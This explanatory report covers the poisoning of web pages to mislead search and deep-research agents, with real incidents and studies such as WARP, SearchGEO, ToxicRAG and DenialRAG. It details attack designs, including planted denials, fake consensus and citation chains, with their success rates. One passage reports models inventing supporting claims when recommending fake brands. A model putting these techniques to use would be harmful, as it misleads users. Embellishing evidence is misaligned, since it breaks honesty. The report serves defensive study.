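# Poisoned web pages, search agents and abstention as a defence

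## Search agents, planted pages and abstention

A search agent is a language model that searches the web, reads the results and writes an answer, usually with citations. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer this mode. A deep-research agent searches and reads over many rounds, then writes a report instead of a short reply. Both read pages from the open web, where anyone can publish, so a person with no access to the model can change its answers by changing what it finds.

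In March 2026 the makers of a televised consumer-protection investigation invented a fitness tracker, the "Apollo-9", and spread fabricated expert reviews, rankings and user testimonials about it across the web. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices for a smart health bracelet. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite the case in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* as a reason for testing search agents against made-up brands.

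A planted claim is a false or unfounded statement that an attacker puts on a web page so that a model will repeat it. A page that carries such a claim is a poisoned page. One possible defence is abstention, in which the system declines to answer and tells the user that there isn't enough support. Whether this helps depends on what the system counts as support, because a poisoned page also appears to support the planted claim.

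### One question from start to finish

When a user asks which smart health bracelet to buy, the model must first decide whether to search. Without a search, it has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for Claude's search function, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information, such as prices or facts about particular products, and answers directly when stable knowledge is enough. Claude would therefore search the web to answer a shopping question.

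Next, the system queries the search tool. Microsoft offers a simple mode that forwards the user's question unchanged, and an agentic mode in which the model manages the search itself. An agent might turn the bracelet question into one query about sensor accuracy and another about prices. Anthropic says that finding a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and comparative research ten or more.

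Each search returns a ranked list of entries, usually with a title, a web address and a snippet, which is the short summary shown under the title. The agent in *DeepPlanner* (2025), a study of planning in deep-research agents, receives ten entries per search. The model reads the snippets before it opens any pages, so a claim planted in a snippet reaches it even if it never opens the page.

The agent then opens the pages that look useful. OpenAI's search tool lets a reasoning model open a page or look for a passage inside it. The model that writes the answer does not always receive the whole page. DeepPlanner's browsing tool returns a summary of the parts relevant to the query, and recent versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write code that filters the results first. Both steps select for relevance, so a planted claim about bracelets can get through when the question is about bracelets.

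The model may search again, using names from the first pages, before it drafts the answer and attaches citations. In Anthropic's tool, each citation includes the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. According to OpenAI's documentation, the list of pages consulted is often longer than the list cited, so a page can shape an answer without being cited.

A deep-research agent adds more structure to the same loop. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of such systems, divides the work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and generating the report. Unlike a single-lookup system, the agent keeps asking questions as it explores, so a planted claim can influence which ones it asks next.

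### Fixed collections and the open web

Much of the research comes from a simpler design, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system answers questions using passages fetched from a document collection. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Software cuts the documents into chunks and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that roughly captures the chunk's meaning. When a question arrives, the retriever selects chunks, typically those whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The system then puts the selected chunks into a prompt, which the model uses to write its answer.

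When a company runs a retrieval system over its own manuals, it knows every document in advance, few people can add one, and a question usually triggers a single retrieval. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) point out in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that the open web differs on each count. Anyone can write to it, and the agent composes its own queries, whose wording an outsider cannot reliably predict.

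An attacker can easily put text on the web but can't be sure an agent will read it. Getting text into a private collection may be very hard, but a passage written to match a known question will probably be retrieved once it is there. PoisonedRAG, an early attack on fixed collections, assumes the attacker can insert passages. Much of the evidence on abstention also comes from fixed collections, where the experimenters decide what the model reads. These results can show how a model treats planted text, but not how often a browsing agent would encounter it.

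### Three ways to tamper with what a model learns or reads

An attacker can corrupt the training data, hide commands in fetched content, or plant false statements in that content. News coverage often conflates these attacks, but defences against one may do nothing against another. A taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning partly by the stage of a system's life at which they occur, which separates attacks during training from attacks during use.

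Poisoning of training data happens before anyone asks the model a question. An attacker might tamper with Wikipedia articles that a developer later collects for training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) estimates that an adversary could corrupt up to 0.27% of a pre-training dataset through Wikipedia alone. Small amounts may be enough. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that nearly the same number of poisoned examples worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on 20 times more clean data. Correcting the article afterwards does not remove the damage, which is in the model's parameters.

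Indirect prompt injection attacks a system while it is answering a question. The attacker hides instructions in content that the system will fetch, hoping that the model will obey them as if they came from its user. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) gives the example of a travel page that contains a command to disregard every cheaper competitor. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion URLs on the live web and confirmed about 15,300 instances on some 11,700 pages. Roughly 70% of the instances were in parts of the page that a browser does not display.

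A planted claim also reaches the model at answer time, but it contains no command. In Schlichtkrull's companion example, the travel page falsely promises a 90% refund three days after purchase. An agent that is looking for the cheapest ticket and believes the page will choose the one the page offers, without disobeying any instructions. The rest of this report is about such claims.

Hidden text can be either an injection or a planted claim. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, placed text in page code that human visitors do not see. They tested one version that gave the agent orders, which is injection, and another that offered it fake evidence, which is a planted claim. The distinction matters because many defences look for commands, so they can work correctly and still miss a planted claim such as the refund promise. Schlichtkrull argues that these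 defences are ineffective against planted claims, since true and false statements generally have the same surface form.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

In the usual threat model, meaning the assumptions a study makes about its attacker, an honest user asks an ordinary question and the attacker wants the answer to include a particular claim or recommendation. The attacker can publish pages or add text to public ones through features open to everyone, such as comments and wiki edits. The attacker cannot alter the search engine, the model or its instructions, and does not see the agent's reasoning.

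The studies differ in what they allow the attacker to do, which affects what their numbers mean. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker edit Wikipedia, try out searches on the same engine and note which editable pages keep coming up. Chen and colleagues rule out control of Wikipedia and of government and university sites. *FORGE* (2026), a study of attacks on deep-research agents, considers two entry points. In one, the attacker controls the agent's local document store, a much stronger power than publishing a page. In the other, the attacker adds documents to the pool of web results, where they must outrank competing pages before the agent uses them.

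Xu and colleagues separate attacks on specific questions known in advance from attacks on a range of future questions about a product or topic. The broader aim is more realistic against search agents, since an attacker rarely knows what a particular user will type. They also distinguish attacks that make a system produce chosen content from attacks that make it refuse legitimate questions. A defence that works by declining to answer could help an attacker who wants refusals.

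### Exposure and adoption

A planted claim can mislead the user only if both exposure and adoption occur. Exposure occurs when planted text enters the model's input, whether through a snippet, a full page or a summary. Adoption occurs when the final answer asserts or recommends what the planted claim states. Mentioning the Apollo-9 to warn against it does not count as adoption. An answer contains a poisoned citation when it cites a poisoned page as support for a planted claim.

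Terms vary between studies. Bi and colleagues use "adoption" when the agent provisionally treats a fake brand as a candidate partway through its work, and "endorsement" when the final answer recommends the brand. Zhang and colleagues count a "mention" whenever the report contains the invented name, which is a looser criterion than adoption. They record citations separately because a report can cite a poisoned page without repeating its claim.

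If the model never adopts the claim without having read it, the probabilities multiply:

Pr(adoption) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(adoption given exposure)

The condition holds well for invented products, which a model has no other reason to name. Zhang and colleagues, who state the same identity for mentions, observed no mentions without exposure. The condition can fail when a planted claim repeats a common myth, because the model may have learned the myth in training. The identity then needs a second term for adoption without exposure.

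If a search agent is asked 200 questions about bracelets and planted text reaches the model on 120 of them, the exposure rate is 0.6. If the model adopts the planted claim on 60 of those 120, the conditional adoption rate is 0.5. The overall adoption rate is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or 60 of the 200 questions. A filter that kept the poisoned page out half the time would reduce that total to 30, as would an abstention rule that left exposure unchanged but halved adoption among the exposed questions.

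Published figures need this decomposition before anyone compares them. An attack success rate is the share of attacked questions on which the attacker achieves the aim, as each study defines it. Chen and colleagues ran search agents on stored search results and put the attacker's pages into the top ranks, so they largely assumed exposure. The highest overall success rate among their 13 models was 31.4%, for Gemini-3-Flash. Zhang and colleagues inserted text into live search results only when the agent had found the chosen page by itself, and one open-source deep-research system, Co-STORM, mentioned the invented entity in 30.7% of runs. Exposure in the Co-STORM runs was 60.6%, so the rate among exposed runs was about 51%, which is the better figure to compare with 31.4%. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the studies used different models, attacks and criteria of success.

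### Declining to answer

A system can abstain on a whole question or on a single claim. If a user asks for the best bracelet, it might reply that it found too little reliable evidence to recommend any, or it might compare four established devices and decline to say anything about a fifth. Abstaining on single claims suits long reports, where one doubtful sentence is a poor reason to withhold the rest, but the system then has to judge the support for each claim. Systems differ considerably in the tests they use to trigger either kind of abstention.

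Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk on answered questions is the share of those answers that are wrong. A system that answers 70 questions out of 100 and gets 7 of the 70 wrong has a coverage of 70% and a risk of 10%. Either number is easy to improve on its own. For example, a system that always declines makes no errors, but it is useless.

The obvious rule is that a system should abstain from any statement that no source supports. Without planted pages, this rule would prevent the system from recommending the Apollo-9, because no page would describe the device. Once the fabricated reviews are online, the same rule permits the recommendation. In one run by Zhang and colleagues, Co-STORM recommended a fictitious restaurant in Austin and cited the Reddit page that carried the planted text. A checker that tested only whether the cited page supported the sentence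 would have passed it.

Requiring a model to answer only what a source supports can stop it from inventing claims, but it can still repeat false claims that an attacker has planted in a source. The rule is weakest on subjects nobody else has written about, where a single poisoned page may be the only evidence. On well-covered subjects, honest pages may contradict the planted claim, and the system then needs a policy for handling the conflict. Schlichtkrull argues more generally that agents need defined behaviour both when they find no evidence and when the evidence disagrees.

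Asking for more sources helps only if the sources are independent, meaning that they do not share an author or an origin. In one of the attacks that Chen and colleagues tested, the agent receives several search results made to look like pages from an institution, a news site and a forum, all written for the same attacker. The agent sees matching statements at different addresses, and the titles, snippets and page text may contain no sign that they share an origin.

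## How planted text reaches the agent

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, posted an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs. He invented a contest in South Dakota, placed himself first, and filled the list with made-up reporters and some real ones who had agreed to be named. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact, he says in the Scientific American podcast interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He had also invented some traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched Google for that subject, the AI Overview (the generated summary above the search results) named two and described their routines.

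Germain's site gets little traffic, but few other pages covered hot-dog-eating journalists, so a system searching for them would have found little besides his page. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's search-trend data for the topic is a flat line.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title from Germain with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot kept naming him. Germain guesses that his claim had a head start, since it already appeared on his website, in several blog posts, and in a BBC article that repeated it to explain that it was false. Nobody has tested this. If he is right, debunking a planted claim can help it by adding another page that matches the query.

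The Apollo-9 demonstration used an invented smart bracelet, a busier subject because real companies sell smart bracelets and write about them. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) describes how an industry insider working for the state broadcaster CCTV used the Liqing GEO Optimization System, a program anyone could buy on a Chinese e-commerce site. Within hours he had invented the product and its specifications and published AI-written reviews under the names of fictional customers and experts. A popular chatbot was soon recommending the device, and three days later several were. China Daily instead says the broadcaster's own reporters created the product. TechRepublic's *China Probe*, which relays a report in the South China Morning Post, adds that the broadcast did not name the two chatbots tested.

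The invented specifications were not subtle. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) lists "quantum-entanglement sensors" among them.

Both cases involved live commercial systems and real web pages, which is rare in this field. They show that a person with a website or a cheap program can get a false claim into a chatbot's answer within days. The accounts do not report how often the chatbots were right, or how often they read the planted text and ignored it.

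### Generative engine optimisation

The "GEO" in the name of the Liqing program stands for generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing and placing web content so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve, summarise or cite it. It succeeds search engine optimisation, which aims for a high place in a list of search results. Zhang and colleagues credit Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) with formalising GEO as an optimisation problem. Aggarwal and colleagues found that authoritative language, citations, quotations and statistics affect whether a source appears in a generated answer.

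Much of this is ordinary marketing. A manufacturer that adds true battery measurements to its product page is doing GEO, and buyers may benefit. But the same techniques also work for false measurements. TechRepublic reports that the man behind the Liqing system said on hidden camera that people in his industry "are basically poisoning" AI.

There is a large grey area between honest marketing and an invented product. Germain mentions an unnamed study of questions that ask for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first. He also found answers that drew on a fake study of a medical product and on sponsored financial content. A company's praise of itself isn't necessarily false, but when a chatbot repeats it in a neutral voice, the reader loses the clue that would have prompted some doubt.

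On 15 May 2026 Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to the opening definition in its spam policies. The earlier version, quoted by Search Engine Land, covered deceiving users and manipulating Google's systems into ranking content highly. Sites that break the policies may rank lower or disappear from the results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that the update introduces no new rules, and Ticong (2026), in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, reports that Google calls it a clarification of rules it already enforced.

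Some of those rules would fit an Apollo-9 campaign well. Google already forbade generating many low-value pages to manipulate rankings, and creating multiple sites to hide the scale of such an operation. Germain's hot-dog page is harder to detect from its form, because it was a single article with nothing hidden in it. Google would have to recognise that the content was false, or that its author meant to deceive. The policy also governs only Google's own search products, so it doesn't directly protect a chatbot that uses another search engine.

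### PoisonedRAG and the two conditions

Researchers first studied planted text in fixed document collections. PoisonedRAG (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can insert passages, knows the question a user will ask, and wants the system to give a wrong answer chosen in advance.

A poisoned passage then has to meet two conditions. Under the retrieval condition, the retriever must select the passage for the target question. Under the generation condition, the model must give the attacker's answer once the passage is in its prompt. The retrieval condition has a simple mathematical form. For a question Q and a text T, a typical retriever computes

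score(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T))

where f and g turn the question and the text into embeddings, and Sim measures how close the embeddings are, usually by cosine similarity or a dot product. The retriever keeps the k texts with the highest scores. The poisoned passage meets the condition if it is one of them.

Planted text must score high enough for the retriever to select it, and it must also change the answer. A copy of the question would score very well but makes no claim that could change the answer, while a persuasive false paragraph may change the answer but score too low to be selected. PoisonedRAG uses a separate part of the passage to meet each requirement. When the attacker cannot inspect the retriever, the passage is the question followed by a generated false claim. The attacker can also insert several passages for each question, which makes poisoned text more likely to appear among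 the top k results.

These conditions correspond to exposure and adoption. Repeating the user's question in the planted text does much less to increase exposure when the target is a search agent, because the agent writes its own queries.

### Attacks with a single document

An attacker has to insert several documents to fill the top k search results. Later attacks use only one document per question, so they suit an attacker who can write to the collection only once. That document will often appear in the prompt beside unpoisoned passages that give the right answer, so the attacker has to write it with those passages in mind.

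CorruptRAG labels the right answer as outdated and presents the attacker's answer as current. AuthChain builds a chain of evidence and adds signs of authority. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas into a story about a change in knowledge. The planted document first acknowledges the accepted answer, then reports invented events that overturned it, and finally attributes the new answer to several institutions. For a question about the cast of a 1995 film, the document acknowledges what the old cast lists contain, describes an invented discovery in the studio's archives, and claims that film archives have corrected the record. An honest passage with the old answer no longer contradicts the poisoned one, because the story already explains why older sources give that answer.

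Lu and colleagues also automate the revision. A language model reads the draft with the question. If it does not produce the attacker's answer, a model rewrites the draft, up to a set number of times. This loop tests only the generation condition. The attacker never queries the target system and doesn't know which retriever it uses.

The tests used 100 questions from each of three standard question sets and four small open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The attack success rate was 86 to 91% on Natural Questions, 74 to 80% on HotpotQA and 61 to 63% on MS-MARCO. For every model and question set, the attack equalled or beat the best rival method, by at most 11 percentage points. Every rival, including PoisonedRAG, could insert only one document per question, which is fewer than PoisonedRAG normally inserts.

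The collections were very small, however. The full Natural Questions collection has about 2.7 million documents, but Lu and colleagues indexed only the 115 to 127 clean passages tied to their 100 questions. The attacker's 100 documents made up nearly half of the indexed documents. They made up a third in HotpotQA and about 1% in MS-MARCO, which had 9,139 clean passages. The attack's success rate was highest in Natural Questions and lowest in MS-MARCO. Collection size may not be the cause, because the question sets also differ in other ways, but the figures of around 90% come from the collection with the fewest clean passages.

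### Pages that many searches return

Zhang and colleagues did not assume that an attacker could edit a page or that an agent would retrieve it. An attacker does not need to predict an agent's queries if different queries on one topic keep returning the same pages. Some of these pages are on sites where anyone can write, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. In the researchers' attack, called WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning), the attacker adds a short text to such a page and waits for agents to fetch it.

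They measure the reach of a page by its recurrence. Let Q be a set of questions on one topic, and let R(q) be the set of pages that an agent retrieves while working on question q. The recurrence of a page u is

ρ(u) = (1/|Q|) × Σ 1[u ∈ R(q)]

where the sum runs over all the questions in Q, and 1[u ∈ R(q)] equals 1 if the agent retrieved the page for that question and 0 if it did not. Recurrence is thus the share of questions on which the agent retrieved the page. One open-source agent, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube page for all 11 questions that compared two vacuum cleaners, which gives that page a recurrence of 1. A high recurrence does not guarantee influence, since the agent may still cut the planted text or pass over it.

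To build the test questions, Zhang and colleagues wrote 230 starting queries on subjects where people tend to consult forums and where manipulation could do harm or make money. A model produced ten rewordings of each. From the resulting 4,334 queries they sampled 11 topic clusters with 176 questions in all, on subjects such as cancelling an internet contract, choosing antivirus software and finding brunch in Detroit. The set leans towards topics on which the attack should work best and was not meant to represent everything people search for.

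The study ran the questions through three open-source systems that obtained live Google results through a commercial interface. STORM researches a topic from several perspectives, Co-STORM runs a conversation among agents, and OmniThink expands a tree of concepts. All three used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, to write their output. Eight platforms with user-generated content accounted for 16.7% of the URLs retrieved by Co-STORM, 18.7% of those retrieved by STORM and 23.4% of those retrieved by OmniThink. In each system, more than half of those user-generated pages came from Reddit.

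STORM retrieved 163 user-generated pages for more than one question in the same cluster, Co-STORM retrieved 54, and OmniThink retrieved 40. STORM and Co-STORM had 37 of these pages in common, so one edit could reach users of both. STORM retrieved 48 recurring pages for questions about cancelling Xfinity internet service, but one for questions about weight-loss supplements. Zhang and colleagues suspect that health authorities and similar sites dominate the results for weight loss, which would leave an attacker little to edit.

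### The simulated attack

Software between each agent and its search results appended the planted text to the genuine content of a chosen page whenever the agent retrieved that page. The searches and the honest pages were real, but the planted text never appeared on the live web.

In the main experiment, the agents read only search snippets of about 25 words, because Reddit blocks the simple page requests these systems make. The planted text was about 13 words long and promoted an invented product or service. For each system and topic, the researchers chose the user-generated page that turned up most often in earlier runs without planted text.

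Zhang and colleagues describe their figures differently in the abstract and the body of the paper. In the abstract, they write that agents retrieved the attacker's content in 57 to 76% of runs and cited it in 38 to 51% of reports. In the introduction, they describe the 38 to 51% as the rate of mentions among runs in which the search engine returned the altered snippet. Their results table confirms that the range counts reports that name the invented product, and only among those runs.

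| Result | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Snippets, one page altered** | | | |
| Exposure | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Poisoned page cited, all runs | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Product mentioned, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Product mentioned, exposed runs only | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| **Full pages, three pages altered** | | | |
| Exposure | 35.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
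| Product mentioned, all runs | 18.8% | 30.7% | 18.3% |
| Product mentioned, exposed runs only | 52.5% | 40.6% | 29.7% |

Across all runs, an attacker who altered one page got the product into 22 to 37% of the reports and got the page cited in 34 to 61%. These rates apply to a user who asks one of these questions without knowing whether the agent will come across the page.

Zhang and colleagues count a run as exposed when the search returns the altered text to the agent, even if that text never reaches the model that writes the answer. Co-STORM adds every returned snippet to its store of findings, so it cited the poisoned page in every exposed run. OmniThink first selects the three chunks most similar to each section of its report, which sometimes excludes the planted text. Its lower citation rate of 37.8% therefore reflects both cases where the text was lost before reaching the model and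 cases where the model read the text but rejected it.

Altering more pages generally raised exposure. With three altered pages per topic, exposure rose to between 66 and 88%, and the invented product appeared in 33 to 46% of all reports. The researchers also simulated an attacker who posts across a whole forum. This worked best on STORM, where exposure reached 90.3% and 51.4% of reports mentioned the product. On OmniThink, exposure rose to 86.4%, but only 20.0% of reports mentioned the product, slightly below the result for a single page.

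### Longer texts and full pages

A system could cite a very short planted text without passing on its message. On the questions about cancelling Xfinity, systems exposed to an eight-word text mentioned the invented service in only 15 to 43% of runs, depending on the system. With about 21 words, Co-STORM mentioned it every time. These individual percentages are rough, and the averages across topics are more reliable. At 13 words, for example, Co-STORM's conditional rate on this topic was 72.2% in the length experiment and 41.2% in the main experiment, each from fewer than 20 exposed runs.

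In a snippet, a planted claim of 13 words makes up a large part of what the agent reads about that page. In the full-page setting, Zhang and colleagues took whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, from an archive and appended a planted passage of about 130 words. The passage made up 0.5 to 3.9% of everything the agent retrieved, but the systems still mentioned the product in 30 to 53% of exposed runs.

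The abstract also mislabels this range. It gives the range as a citation rate for poisoning an entire subreddit (one of Reddit's topic forums), but the results table shows that it covers mentions in exposed runs, with three pages altered per topic.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a full page dilutes the effect of the planted text but does not eliminate it. They compare the full-page results with the snippet attack on one page, which shows hardly any change for Co-STORM. The snippet attack on three pages is a closer match because both attacks then alter the same number of pages. Compared with that attack, the conditional rates fall by 9 to 12 percentage points in all three systems, even though the planted passage was ten times as long. Their conclusion still holds, but the dilution is larger than their comparison suggests.

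### How far the simulation favours the attacker

Some design choices worked against the attacker. The planted text always came last on the page, which is the worst position because a system may cut the page short. A real attacker could try to get a comment moved towards the top of a thread.

Other choices in the study also helped the attack. The researchers selected their targets from the agents' own retrieval records, which a real attacker could not see, so an outsider would sometimes choose a worse page. The model that wrote the planted passages saw 80% of the questions in each cluster. The snippet experiment assumes that the search engine displays the attacker's 13 words, but a person who comments on a long thread cannot control which 25 words the engine shows. That assumption seems the most doubtful in the study, and it makes the full-page results the better guide to an ordinary forum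 comment, at least for agents that can read the full thread.

A search index lags behind the web, so a new comment takes a while to appear in search results, and a moderator may delete it before then. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long planted comments stay up.

### The supplement forums

After Zhang and colleagues released a draft of their paper, moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements reported that people were already attempting such manipulation, and at least one forum changed its moderation practices. These reports are evidence of real attacks, but not of how often they succeed. The researchers estimated the possible damage with a further simulation.

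The test used 460 questions from supplement forums, such as whether to take a compound or whether it is safe, after rewording and removal of duplicates. All were about compounds with little good evidence behind them, most of which the US drug regulator has not approved. The questions were run through Co-STORM in the snippet setting. The planted text promoted a compound that does not exist.

The agent was exposed to the planted text on 99 of the 460 questions (21.5%), and 46 reports (10%) named the invented compound. Zhang and colleagues call these recommendations, but they counted only whether the name appeared. The example they print includes a claim that some users switched to the compound for better results, which a hopeful reader could easily take as advice.

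The 10% rate is lower than Co-STORM's 30.7% in the main experiment almost entirely because the agent found the planted text less often. Exposure fell from 60.6% to 21.5% because the supplement questions were more varied and fewer of them led to the same page. When the agent did find the text, it mentioned the compound almost as often as before, in 46.5% of runs compared with 50.6%.

### Gemini and OpenAI

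Zhang and colleagues could not run the attack on commercial deep-research products. Those products search from the company's own servers, where outsiders can't alter the results, and publishing false claims on the live web would have misled real people. Instead, they gave the 176 questions to Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research without poisoning and counted the citations.

User-generated pages accounted for 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1%) and three of OpenAI's 748 (0.4%). Gemini cited 102 user-generated pages in answers to more than one question in the same cluster, and every cluster had at least one such page. One YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity received 19 citations.

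The count does not establish that OpenAI's system resists the attack. OpenAI's reports contained only about four citations each, against 29 for Gemini. The system may avoid forums when it searches, or it may read them and cite something else. In the second case, a planted claim could reach its model without appearing in the citations. Gemini's figure is likewise a minimum for what it reads. It shows that the system draws on pages an attacker could edit, but not how often Gemini would repeat what the attacker wrote there. Both products have also changed since these runs, which used an OpenAI model based on o4-mini and a Gemini preview from December 2025.

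Other systems also cite pages that outsiders can easily modify. Such pages made up 7 to 30% of the sources cited by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash in search mode, according to Mochizuki and colleagues (2025), as reported by Zhang and colleagues.

Google's revised spam policy offers limited help with such pages. Google counts forum comments with optimised links as spam, but a planted claim only needs to name a product. The main penalty is to rank a site lower or remove it from its results, and few people would want a search engine to bury a useful thread because of one bad comment. The forum's moderators and editors are best placed to remove the comment, but they may not notice it. On Chinese Wikipedia, one editor wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history, and nobody exposed them until 2022, more than a decade later.

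## Why a model adopts a planted claim it has read

A model that has read a planted claim may ignore it, mention it and reject it, or repeat it as true. Chen and colleagues built a test called SearchGEO to compare how often different kinds of planted text lead a model to repeat the claim as true. They wrote 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, consumer technology and legal problems. They prepared a checked reference answer for each question and invented a product or service for the attacker to promote.

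Each of thirteen models answered every question seven times, once with clean search results and once under each of six attacks. In the attacked runs, the attacker's entries replaced either the top result or the top three results in the stored Google results. The first search in each attacked run returned planted text. If the model later searched for something quite different, it received live results with no planted text.

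GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each answer recommended the attacker's product. A recommendation counted even with a routine caveat, such as advice to see a doctor. After the researchers corrected one mistaken verdict, none of the 572 clean runs counted as a success for the attacker. GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the models being tested, but Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdicts on a sample of its answers.

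### Commands and evidence

| Attack | What the model receives | Average success | Highest success on one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text, command | An order to the model, in page code that readers do not see | 0.3% | 2.3% (Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Hidden text, false evidence | An invented finding in the same hidden places | 2.4% | 18.2% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Snippet that differs from the page | The claim in the snippet, above a neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% (MiniMax M2.7) |
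| Forged authority | One page that looks like the work of an institution or expert | 14.2% | 27.3% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Apparent consensus | Three pages of different types that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Chain of citations | A fake authority, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% | 75.0% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |

Across all six attacks, success ranged from 0.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash. Commands almost never worked. On Gemini 3 Flash, a hidden command succeeded on one of the 44 questions, while false evidence in the same hidden places succeeded on eight. Chen and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which mainly targets commands, as do the defences Schlichtkrull criticised.

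The figure for snippets is low compared with the simulated forum attack in the previous section, where 13 planted words got an invented product into roughly half of the exposed reports on two systems. This may be because the agents in the forum attack read only snippets, while the model in SearchGEO usually also received the page text, which never mentioned the product. The forum study also counted reports that merely mentioned the product.

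The subject of the question mattered too. The chain of citations succeeded in 65.7% of consumer-technology cases but only 18.2% of finance cases.

### Several pages by one author

Chen and colleagues varied the number of planted results on one model, Gemini 3 Flash. Showing it the same institutional page two or three times made hardly any difference, but adding pages of different types raised the consensus attack's success rate from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Moving the three pages from the top of the list to the middle or bottom had no significant effect.

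Gemini 3 Flash therefore seems to discount exact copies but to count differently written pages as separate support, even though one attacker wrote them all. On the ten models from other companies, the chain of citations was at least as effective as the three pages that did not cite one another, even though it should be easier to recognise as fake because the review and the forum post openly rely on the same fake authority.

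Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, also found that more planted pages had more effect. Their benchmark shares the name FORGE with the deep-research study mentioned earlier, but in theirs the model does no searching. It receives ten stored web pages and is asked to recommend products, usually five. In some of the pages, the researchers replaced the most prominent real brand with an invented one and changed nothing else. The main experiment, in Chinese, covers 12 models and 225 types of product.

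With the top three pages altered, the models recommended the fake brand in 13.3% to 73.8% of cases. Luo and Chen also varied the number of altered pages, using digital products and six open-weights models (those whose parameters anyone can download). The fake brand appeared in 2 to 27% of answers when only the top page was altered, and in 44 to 100% when all ten were.

The claim in the paper's title holds only when the altered page is in the top position. In any lower position, a single altered page fooled the six models in 1 to 4% of cases on average. An attacker may be able to reach the top position, because sites that accept user posts held it for 52.4% of the queries.

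The two studies had different results on the effect of rank, but they tested different things. Chen and colleagues moved three pages written to promote a product, whereas Luo and Chen moved one page in which only a name had changed. A page that argues for its product may be harder for a model to ignore, whatever its rank, though neither study tested this directly.

Luo and Chen also tried a filter that kept a brand only if at least four of the ten pages named it. This removed the fake brand in 90% of cases, but it also removed 63% of the real brands that the models had recommended. The threshold also suited the test, since the researchers had altered exactly three pages, and an attacker who altered four would have passed the filter.

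Models sometimes added supporting claims of their own. When Claude Opus 4.7 recommended a fake brand of screen protector, it wrote that technical communities often recommended the brand and that the protector had survived repeated drop tests. Neither claim appeared in the altered pages. Depending on the model, answers that recommended the fake brand contained 1.5 to 11 times as many phrases of this kind as answers that did not. A user who reads such an answer may think that far more evidence supports the brand than a few altered pages.

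### What the model already knows

The fake brand appeared in 81.7% of answers about restaurants but 22.8% of answers about phones and computers. To find out why, Luo and Chen asked the open-weights models for recommendations without giving them any pages. In categories where the models named the same real brands, the attack tended to do worse (a correlation of -0.65 across the 15 categories). Models have probably read much more about the leading phone makers than about restaurants in Shenzhen, so an invented restaurant has less to compete with.

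However, a model's knowledge from training is a poor filter for planted claims, because a system that trusts only what it already knew has little reason to search. When Luo and Chen allowed each model to recommend only brands that it had named without reading anything, this removed the fake brand in 95% of cases but also removed 68% of the real recommendations.

On factual questions, an attacker often has to displace an answer the model has learned. Most earlier attacks avoided mentioning that answer, but *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) explicitly denies it. Its planted passage, of at most 100 words, gives the false answer, describes the right one as a common mistake, and explains how the mistake supposedly arose. For a television season of 23 episodes, the passage gives 24 and attributes the lower figure to summaries that counted a two-part finale as one episode.

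They tested the attack on eight models and fixed document collections, using 100 questions from each of three standard sets. The system had answered every question correctly before the attack. On the four models used to test variations of the passage, removing the denial lowered the attack's success rate by an average of 17 percentage points, more than any other change. Keeping the denial but leaving out the right answer lowered it by about 9 points. The denial apparently works best when it names the exact answer the model would otherwise give.

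Denying the right answer succeeded as an attack in 83.5% of cases on four smaller or cheaper models and 53.2% on four stronger ones. The success rate of CorruptRAG, which presents the right answer as outdated, fell less, from 76.5% to 64.7%. On GPT-5.5, CorruptRAG succeeded in 69 to 91% of cases, depending on the question set, compared with 31 to 44% for the denial. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can check a denial against its memory but cannot determine from memory alone whether a fact has since changed.

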